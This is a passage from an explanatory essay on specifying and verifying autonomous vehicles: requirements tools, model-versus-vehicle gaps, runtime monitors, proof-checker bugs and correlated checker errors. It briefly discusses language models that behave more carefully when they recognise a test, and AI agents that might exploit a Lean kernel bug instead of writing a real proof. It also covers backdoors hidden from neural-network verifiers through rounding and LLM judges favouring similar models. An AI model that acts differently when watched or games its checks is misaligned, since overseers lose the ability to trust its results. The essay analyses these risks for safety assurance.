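*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper about a robot that helps people dress, explains that FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable. Suppose a second requirement forbids braking when a lorry is close behind. No controller can satisfy both requirements when there is an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind, so the engineers have to decide which requirement takes priority.

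*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people still have to translate their original requirements into FRET's language. The language also can't directly express some requirements, such as those that count events over time. Language models could do the translation, but the evidence from real systems is less encouraging than LeetProof's result. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested models on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models identified individual facts well but struggled to combine them when a requirement contained nested conditions or implied timing. One such requirement was to average the angles from two navigation modules unless the system switched to a single module or regained its GPS signal.

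Traffic rules add another difficulty, because someone has to supply numbers that the rule leaves out. Suppose the rule is to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If that vehicle travels at speed w and can brake at rate c, it covers w²/2c before it stops. The car behind travels at v, brakes at b and may take one decision cycle T to react, so it needs a gap of at least

vT + v²/2b − w²/2c.

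With both vehicles at 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the gap must be at least 2 m if the front vehicle can brake at c = 5 m/s², and at least 17 m if c = 8 m/s². A language model can easily write this formula, but whoever chooses c decides how closely the car may follow.

### Why "recognise a pedestrian" has no formal specification

The newer version of FRET lets engineers attach probabilities to requirements, so they could require the car to detect a pedestrian within 30 m with a probability of at least 0.999. However, "pedestrian" in the resulting formula is only the name of a true-or-false variable, and the formula doesn't define when the variable should be true.

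Sorting a list is easy to specify because the right output depends only on the input and must contain the same items in increasing order. Pedestrian detection is harder to specify because a camera image doesn't always determine whether a person is there. A life-size poster can produce almost the same pixels as a real woman, and a child hidden behind a van doesn't appear in the image at all. Even when the image contains enough information, a formula that always gave the right answer from the pixels would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so engineers would install it in the car instead of using it to check a neural network.

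Engineers could instead define a pedestrian in physical terms, as a person on foot within 30 m. To prove that a network meets this definition, they would need a model of how people appear on camera in every pose, outfit and kind of weather. They would also have to decide whether to include someone in a wheelchair, a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a worker halfway out of a manhole.

In practice, developers use images that people have labelled as a very large set of example-based tests. Labels can show that a network is wrong about a particular image, but they don't define the right answer for unlabelled images. AI can suggest unusual cases, and may well produce more than a team of engineers would, but people still have to decide how the car should treat each one.

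Engineers can sometimes avoid the definition, for example by requiring a car to stay still after any contact. A car could also treat every solid object in its path as something it must not hit, but it would then stop for harmless debris.

### What would settle the dispute

The experiments on short programs start from a requirement that somebody has already made fairly clear, so they can't settle whether AI can specify an autonomous vehicle. A better test would use the design documents of vehicles that later had accidents or recalls. Researchers would ask experienced engineers who didn't know what had happened, and models whose training data ended before the incident, to write specifications from those documents. They would then count how many incidents each specification ruled out, checking, for example, whether the Cruise specification required the car to stay still after contact and whether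 the Waymo one covered closed freeway lanes.

If the models' specifications ruled out more incidents than the engineers' did, the case for automatic specification would be strong. If both missed the same incidents because the documents never mentioned the danger, automation would save time without making the specification safer. The researchers would also need to count the ordinary manoeuvres each specification forbids, since a rule that the car must never move would prevent all these accidents.

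## Do results about a model hold for the real vehicle?

A vehicle can have the right specification and still crash, because synthesis, proof and simulation all work on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". Supporters and sceptics of automation both accept this, but they disagree about whether engineers can measure the difference between model and vehicle well enough to allow for it. Sceptics argue that engineers can measure only the differences they think of.

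A modest error in the braking car's model can lead to a crash even when the proof is valid. The model assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but on a wet road they deliver only 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 m to stop instead of 40 m. A car that brakes at rate b over a distance d slows from 20 m/s to √(20² − 2bd). With b = 4 and d = 40, that is √80, so the car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). A synthesis tool that assumed 5 m/s² would return the same 42 m threshold, and the car would pass every run in a simulator set to 5 m/s².

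Much smaller errors matter too. If the brakes are only 1% weaker than the model assumes, a car that starts braking 40 m from the obstacle hits it at 2 m/s. The impact speed grows with the square root of the error, so it rises fastest over the first few per cent.

### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of some streets at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turns right at a junction, where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's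 centre.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team picked seven cases to repeat on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two had settings far from those of any unsafe case.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distance on the track |
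|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20–7.89 m |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36–9.00 m |

Of the eight track runs of the unsafe cases, five were unsafe (62.5%), including one that ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe (93.3%). With only eight runs of the unsafe cases, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The 23 runs also covered only seven situations.

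Simulation was useful for choosing what to test. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs. Only one in 50 cases was unsafe, so testing cases picked at random would have taken too much track time.

The results are much less reassuring for estimating a failure rate. Cases that were safe in simulation make up 98% of the total, so if one in 15 of them turned out unsafe on the track, they would account for more than 80% of the real unsafe runs. This probably overstates the problem, since the team chose cases close to failures. However, the two cases far from any failure had only five track runs in total, too few to show that safe simulations rarely turn out unsafe on the track. The simulated distance wasn't a reliable warning either. The borderline case that produced a near miss had kept the car 5.85 m away in simulation, further than one of the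 cases labelled safe.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatch. GPS errors could change where the car started, and a person had to trigger the dummy when a countdown ended. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory, which changed its timing.

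The version of Apollo dated from January 2019, and both driving software and simulators have improved so much since then that these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. In the Guardrails flights of 2024, the X-62A slightly exceeded its g-force limit because the model of its actuators was simplified. This mismatch was much smaller than the one on the track, and the engineers could identify its cause. But the flights tested a model of an aircraft's motion, which is easier to get right than a model of how a hesitating pedestrian appears to a car's sensors.

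### The fault in Alice

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out an interaction between parts that engineers understand individually. Alice was a driverless van that a Caltech-led team entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for autonomous vehicles. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, report that while turning left into traffic in its third qualifying task, Alice left its planned path and began stopping and starting in the middle of a busy junction. It nearly crashed, and the organisers disqualified it.

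Three pieces of software, each reasonable on its own, had interacted badly. A planner drew the path, and an obstacle-avoidance system braked hard if the van strayed too far from it. A third program limited how sharply the van could steer at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism. When the planner drew a tight turn, the slow-moving van couldn't follow it and drifted off the path. The obstacle-avoidance system then braked, and slowing the van tightened the steering limit further. The planner responded with an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

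Braking made things worse because the limit allows less steering at lower speeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it allows 5 degrees of steering for every metre per second of speed, and the turn needs 15 degrees. At 4 m/s the van can steer up to 20 degrees and follow the path, but at 2 m/s it can steer only 10 degrees and runs wide.

The team had driven Alice for more than 300 miles in tests without seeing this. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues add in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* that it had not appeared in thousands of hours of simulation either. Engineers had tested each component separately, against informal assumptions about how the others would behave.

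After the competition, the researchers wrote a formal model of the van and its steering controller that allowed the planner and the brakes to do anything. They then looked for an invariant that would ensure the van stayed near its path. Limiting the van's distance from the path wasn't enough, because a van can be close to the path but pointing away from it. ("The gap is not negative" fails for the braking car for much the same reason.) So the invariant also had to limit the van's heading and require a speed high enough that the steering limit didn't interfere.

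The proof holds only if turns are not too sharp for the length of the path segments, the controller updates often enough for the van's top speed, and the brakes don't come on too often or at low speed. The analysis gives each condition as a formula, so programmers can check whether a planned path meets it. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that the trouble came from an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planner's paths, not from an inherent flaw in the design.

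Alice is good evidence that a formal model can expose a fault that a lot of testing has missed. It is weaker evidence that a model would have exposed the fault before the failure, because this one was written afterwards, when the steering limit was already known to matter. A model without that limit could have led to a valid proof that the van stays on its path. The actual proof also depends on a condition on the brakes, so it doesn't cover braking at low speed, which an obstacle-avoidance system must sometimes do.

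### Requirements that the hardware could not meet

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot arm for catching dead rocket motors in orbit. The arm has to find a good place to grip the motor's nozzle, close its gripper and pull the motor closer. The team wrote the arm's requirements in NASA's FRET tool, proved that some of them hold for a model of the grasping software, and generated monitors to check others against logs from a simulator and a laboratory testbed.

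Two requirements held in simulation but failed in the laboratory. One called for a grip force of 180 N, the gripper's maximum, which the real gripper couldn't always reach. The other called for a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 m, but the safety mode limited the real arm to a shorter pull. The team changed the requirements to 100–180 N and 0.2–0.5 m, and the hardware then met them.

The monitors worked as intended, revealing hardware limits that the simulator had left out. Loosening a requirement until the hardware passes is riskier. It was probably justified here, because a system that needs its gripper's maximum force every time has no margin, and the team chose the new range by experiment. The team also showed that the monitors could detect a dangerously weak grip by reducing the force to 40 N and letting the motor slip. But if a particular motor needed 150 N, the new requirement would accept a grip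 too weak to hold it.

Comparing a simulator with hardware can't reveal a mistake that both share. One requirement was that the target be motionless before the arm touches it. The team met this in both the simulator and the hardware tests by not moving the target, and acknowledges that a real mission would need a way to tell whether the debris is motionless.

### Allowing for errors in the model

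One remedy is to use a cautious model, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, with a range in place of each exact number. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a clock that may run fast or slow by up to a fraction ρ, so after t seconds it shows between (1 − ρ)t and (1 + ρ)t. A proof that covers this whole range holds for every real clock that stays within it.

For the braking car, allowing for brakes as weak as 4 m/s² raised the threshold to 52 m. Suppose the software also sometimes takes 0.15 s to decide instead of 0.1 s, and the sensor overstates the gap by up to 1 m. The car may then travel 3 m before the next decision and be 1 m closer than it appears. Adding these to the 50 m braking distance gives a threshold of 50 + 3 + 1 = 54 m. With that threshold, full braking on a dry road stops the car at least 10 m short.

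The guarantee holds for the real vehicle only if the real values stay inside the assumed ranges and the model includes every important quantity. Ice could reduce braking to 1 m/s², and the car would then need 200 m to stop. A car that allowed for ice every day would be useless in a city, so engineers would exclude ice from its operational design domain. The guarantee would then depend on the car's ability to recognise ice.

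### Measuring the gap

Engineers can get the ranges from conformance testing, in which they give the model and the real vehicle the same inputs and measure how much the results differ. If the model always stops the car at least 3 m short, and the real car's position never differs from the model's by more than 1 m, the real car stops at least 2 m short.

A useful measure of the difference between model and vehicle has to cover timing as well as position, because a car that reaches the right place a second late may encounter a pedestrian there. The Skorokhod distance covers both and measures the worst mismatch instead of the average. If two otherwise identical journeys differ by 1 m at a single point, or if one runs 1 s behind the other, the distance is 1. A guarantee about the model also holds for the vehicle if the guarantee's margin is large enough to cover this distance.

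Fremont and colleagues calculated the distance for four of their track runs, after setting the simulator to match what had happened on the track. The average for each run was between 5 and 11. The safest of their seven simulated cases cleared the 2.5 m limit by only 3.45 m, which is less than any of these averages, so no guarantee could carry over. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from one another by about 1 to 4. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A test with such variable results is less likely to give the same result on the track.

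Even a small measured distance between the car's behavior and the model's applies only to the journeys tested, so tests on dry roads can't measure how far the car departs from its model in the rain.

### Checking the model while the vehicle runs

Since no set of tests covers all future conditions, engineers can also check the model while the vehicle is operating. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, generates a monitor for this check from a verified model. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors work like those in the Simplex architecture, but they come with a proof of correctness and check the vehicle's motion as well as its controller's decisions.

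In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the model could have gone from the previous measured state to the current one. At 20 m/s, the model of the braking car allows only two outcomes. Either the car keeps its speed, which requires a gap of at least 42 m at the start of the cycle, or it brakes and its speed falls to 19.5 m/s. On the wet road the speed falls only to 19.6 m/s, which matches neither outcome, so the monitor raises an alarm after a tenth of a second.

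By then, however, the car may be 38 m from the obstacle and need 48 m to stop. The car would usually respond to an alarm by braking as hard as possible, but it is already doing that. The weakness appears only when the car brakes hard. Gentle braking earlier in the journey wouldn't have revealed it, because a wet road still allows a deceleration of 2 m/s².

Real sensors have measurement error, which delays detection. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to vehicles that can't measure everything exactly. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, a monitor that compares readings and never raises a false alarm could need half a second to detect the wet road, and the car covers 9.5 m in that time.

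The alarm is more useful for the next obstacle than for this one, because the car could then assume a deceleration of 4 m/s² and start braking at 52 m. But Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weak brakes but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to choose the response in advance and show that it is safe. They also have to include the right quantities in the model, because the monitor can check only the quantities included there.

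### Joining tests to proofs

When engineers combine several kinds of evidence, they have to track which conclusion depends on which assumption. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this with contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can support it with a proof in Lean, simulated tests or an outside source such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool combines the contracts into an assurance case and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system is safe.

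One example is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate to within a metre if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. The system uses the middle of the three readings. If two readings are within a metre of the true distance, the middle one must be too, whatever the third is. A proof therefore covers every situation in which both the radar and the laser meet their conditions. These made up 35% of the situations in the example, so the team could spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

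The overall figure is an average of the proven and tested parts, weighted by the share each covers. If tests show that the distance is accurate at least 90% of the time in the 65% not covered by proof, the overall figure is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5%. In the experiment, eight hours of simulation supported a 94.59% probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of simulation gave a better result than eight hours without them. In a second example, with a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower limit rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The team wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

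These figures apply to simplified examples, and 94.59% still allows more than one failure in 20. More importantly, Vin and colleagues state that the results are sound only for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They also assume that full braking slows the car by a given amount at least 99% of the time, which the tool doesn't establish for the real brakes. Because the tool adds up the possible failures of the components, that assumption limits the final figure to 99%, however long anyone tests the sensors.

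Contracts still make the gap easier to manage, because the assumption about the brakes appears as a separate entry in the assurance case. Engineers can test it on a real wet road, and if it fails, they can see which conclusions depended on it and which proofs they can keep.

### When the system can recognise a test

This problem also affects language models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. An invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files might reveal that a workplace is simulated. If such signs make the model more careful, even thousands of runs without a failure show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because the runs don't come from the conditions of real use, and more runs of the same kind won't correct this. Testers can make the scenarios harder to distinguish from real work, for example by building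 them from records of real tasks, but they also need to monitor the model after release.

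## Can one automated tool be trusted to check another?

The tools that test and verify autonomous systems are programs too, and they have bugs. If a faulty verifier approves the braking car's mistyped threshold of 40 m, the car is no safer than without a verifier. A second verifier helps only if it catches the mistake. Engineers need to know which parts of a tool must work correctly for its approval to count as evidence of safety, and how much evidence another tool adds.

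### Proof kernels and certificates

A checking tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim. Large verifiers contain a lot of search code, and nobody can be confident that all of it is correct. Proof assistants avoid this problem by keeping the search code out of the trusted base.

In a design that goes back to computer scientist Robin Milner, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only a small kernel can create. Each function in the kernel applies one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B".

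Lean and Rocq write out the whole proof and have the kernel check it. This takes more memory, but anyone can export the proof and run a different checker on it.

Certificates do the same job for other tools. If a solver finds a counterexample, the user can check it by running the program on it. If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust the whole solver unless it also supplies a proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* shows how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

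Some neural-network verifiers now also produce certificates. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes those produced by Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that rounds numbers, so it can make some of the same errors as the verifier. Researchers have also built a separate checker in Imandra, a language that supports exact arithmetic and lets them prove the checker sound.

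Even a perfect kernel confirms only the theorem stated in the file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could easily have assumed so.

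### How rounding defeats neural-network verifiers

A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. In a format that keeps about 16 significant digits, 10¹⁶ + 1 becomes 10¹⁶. Suppose a neuron adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶, which should give 1. The computer gets 0 if it adds them in that order, but 1 if it adds the two large numbers first.

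In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors matter in practice. For a pretrained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved the robustness claims of a "complete" verifier, a kind that is supposed to settle every case exactly. They also built networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

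In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network from the verifier. They could defeat this attack by changing the network's weights very slightly, but they expected other attacks to work.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neural networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some of these verifiers allowed for rounding in their own calculations, but they still bounded the network's output under exact arithmetic instead of the output the deployed computer would produce. The two can differ, and some computers don't add numbers in the same order every time.

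An ordinary driving network is unlikely to contain such a trap by accident. The attacks matter most when a manufacturer buys a network from someone else and relies on the verifier to show that it is safe.

Jia and Rinard propose modeling the rounding accurately or allowing a margin that covers it. The verification competition's new rules on counterexamples deal with part of the problem, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses robustness on computers that round. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a tool that can prove a verifier's mathematical method sound for networks of any design. However, the tool works from a description that leaves out the implementation, so rounding and coding errors can remain.

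### Faults around the proved part

When a verified program fails, the fault is often in something the proof didn't cover. In 2011, tests by Yang and colleagues of the verified compiler CompCert found wrong-code errors in its front end, which nobody had proved correct at the time, but none in the proved parts. CompCert also produced PowerPC instructions with numbers as low as −44,432 in a field that can't go below −32,768. The proof hadn't ruled this out because its model of the processor left out the size of the field.

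In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked systematically for such faults in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Through review and testing they found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results.

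A more recent case is a ZIP program written and partly verified in Lean. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how automated testing found that a 156-byte ZIP file could make Lean's runtime write past the end of a buffer. The runtime is the code that supports every running Lean program, and the proof assumed it was correct. Testing also found a way to crash the program through its unverified file parser.

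These results support proof more than they undermine it, since the proved code held up well each time. They also show where to test; the equivalent in a vehicle would be the code that converts sensor signals into the distances and speeds a verified controller uses.

A compiler can also be compromised on purpose. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984):

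1. Someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. They also make it add both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler.
3. They compile the compiler once and delete the changes from its source code.

The source code now looks clean, but every new compiler built with the compromised one is compromised too. Reviewing or verifying the source code would not reveal this.

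David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) proposes a defence that uses a second compiler from elsewhere. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with and always produces the same output from the same input, the final program should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as it doesn't have the same backdoor as the suspect compiler. Proofs about compiled code, such as Zellic's, deal with the threat more directly.

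### Errors in a program that grades other programs

Most automated checks are ordinary test programs that are not backed by a proof or kernel. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote such programs to grade AI agents on restoring old software and building engineering tools from specifications. They found 28 defects in their own graders, and had first blamed the AI for all but one of them.

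Twenty-four of the defects caused graders to reject correct work, and only two caused them to accept incorrect work. But people investigate a surprising failure more often than a pass, so they are more likely to overlook defects that let incorrect work through. The counts therefore don't show that graders usually err on the side of caution.

Both of the defects that made graders too lenient could plausibly occur in a vehicle project. One grader gave full marks for passing 90% of cases, so a program that generates circuits could pass with 12 of 13 designs right, even though a solver had proved the remaining one wrong. The other grader, for a fluid simulator, gave full marks to 134 lines of code that did no simulation. The code used formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of zero, which the grader accepted without recalculating. A driving simulator that accepts the car's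 own estimate of its distance from a pedestrian would have the same defect.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

Kernels are much smaller than compilers or simulators, but they can still have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of a complicated definition. An invalid definition could therefore get through and produce a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers released a fix within days.

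AI was finding several such bugs at the time. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had helped find another one a few days earlier. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs in all, two of which could also get invalid proofs past a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added three more, all of which OpenAI's internal models had found.

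The September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they hardly threaten an engineer who writes honest proofs. But an AI agent told to produce a proof might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an agent do this to Lean unless someone asked it to.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, closely supervised Claude as it wrote a Lean kernel called con-leche and proved that the kernel can't accept a contradiction unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

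The trusted base is now smaller, but it still includes Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program. A bug in any of these could let a false proof through. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A user can run both versions, which rely on different compilers and runtimes.

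### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Using two versions makes sense only if they don't fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working independently from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

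Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on every version. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed on the same test about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight versions failed together. Chance couldn't plausibly explain so many shared failures, so they rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently.

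Redundancy still reduced failures. The average version failed about 700 times per million tests, and their counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 37 times, or 19 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. The programmers were students and all solved the same problem, so the figures will differ for other projects.

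### Why separate checkers miss the same faults

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical model of how difficult cases lead separate programmers to make the same mistakes. The model is about versions of a program, but it applies equally well to checkers.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults escape both.

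Now suppose that one fault in ten is hard, and each checker misses a hard fault 90% of the time. To miss 10% overall, a checker must miss about 1.1% of the easy faults. The share that escapes both is then

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 0.081,

or about 8%. The second checker has reduced the escaping faults from 10% to 8% instead of to 1%. Ten such checkers would still let 3.5% through.

In general, let θ be the chance that a checker misses a particular fault. The share that escapes both checkers is the average of θ², which equals

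(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Otherwise, two checkers of the same kind always do worse together than independence predicts, even if they run without any contact with each other.

This is also why measuring each checker separately isn't enough. In both examples, each checker misses 10% of faults, but the combined miss rates differ by a factor of eight. Engineers have to run both checkers on the same faults and count how many both miss.

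### Several checkers for one proof

Lean is a recent example from outside the laboratory. Its users can recheck a proof with nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, or with lean4lean, which closely follows the official kernel. The table shows how both checkers performed on four of the bugs that could make the official kernel accept a false proof in 2026.

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
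|---|---|---|
| July: skipped check in a complicated definition | A week-old version accepted the false proof because of a different bug | Had the same bug |
| September: wrong reuse of earlier equality tests | Rejected the false proofs | Not reported |
| September: skipped check on an expression's type | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
| September: overflow of a memory counter in Lean's runtime | Unaffected | Not reported |

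The July bug shows why a checker that copies another's design adds little assurance. lean4lean had the same fault because its code for such definitions is a port of the official kernel's. Lean's catalogue of checkers describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation".

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the memory they use. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura gave some examples. OpenAI had used AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other argument is stronger. Lean's kernel contains the rules for complicated data types, whereas Isabelle derives them outside its kernel from a few simple axioms, so a mistake there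 can't produce a contradiction. The July bug was in the kind of code that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel.

The false Collatz proof also shows a limit of the Eckhardt–Lee model, which treats faults as accidents. A proof would rarely trigger two unrelated bugs by accident, but an opponent can search for an input that triggers both. The AI-assisted proof did trigger both, though Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence. Against an opponent, the two failure rates matter less than whether any input fools both checkers. The same applies to a development loop that keeps rewriting a controller until every checker accepts it.

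### A tested channel and a proved one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex, and engineers have tested it. Channel B is simple enough to prove correct, but the proof might be flawed.

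Let p be the chance that A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and q the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that some emergency exists in which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels do, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a system failure is therefore at most

p × q.

With two tested channels, this multiplication would be wrong. If A has just failed, the emergency is probably a hard one, so B is more likely than usual to fail too. But whether B is perfect depends on whether engineers made a mistake in it, not on the emergency, so A's failure in a particular emergency doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect.

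For example, if A fails in one emergency in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails in at most one emergency in a million. The formula pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so the real failure rate may be much lower.

The arrangement resembles a neural network driving a car under a verified monitor. But the calculation treats p and q as known, and in practice engineers have to estimate them. The same wrong assumption could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability C that both channels share a fatal flaw, and assuming that the system always fails if they do. The limit becomes

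C + (1 − C) × p × q.

If C is one in 1,000, the limit rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. A monitor that uses the same camera as the driving network could easily share such a flaw. Improving the proof or running more tests would then make almost no difference.

No test can measure q directly, so engineers have to estimate it from the quality of the proof and the tools. The recent bugs in Lean are a reason not to set q very low, though a verified kernel would support a lower value.

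### Language models checking language models

Companies increasingly ask one language model to review what another has written. Several studies have measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Many of those models are now out of date, but the trend suggests that better models alone won't remove the problem.

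*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend. It also found that a judge model gives higher scores to models that resemble it, so a good score may partly measure resemblance.

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compared ten models from five families on three code benchmarks. Choosing the program that most resembled the others often selected a mistake that several models shared, even when another model had produced a correct program. Choosing for diversity achieved up to 95% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made.

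In an early experiment by Zietsman (2026), Claude reviewed five short programs with textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and found every bug in every run. Zietsman then tested four models on five programs with bugs that break a convention in a particular industry. The models reviewed the programs five times each, without a specification.

| Rule that the program breaks | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
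|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity billing | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

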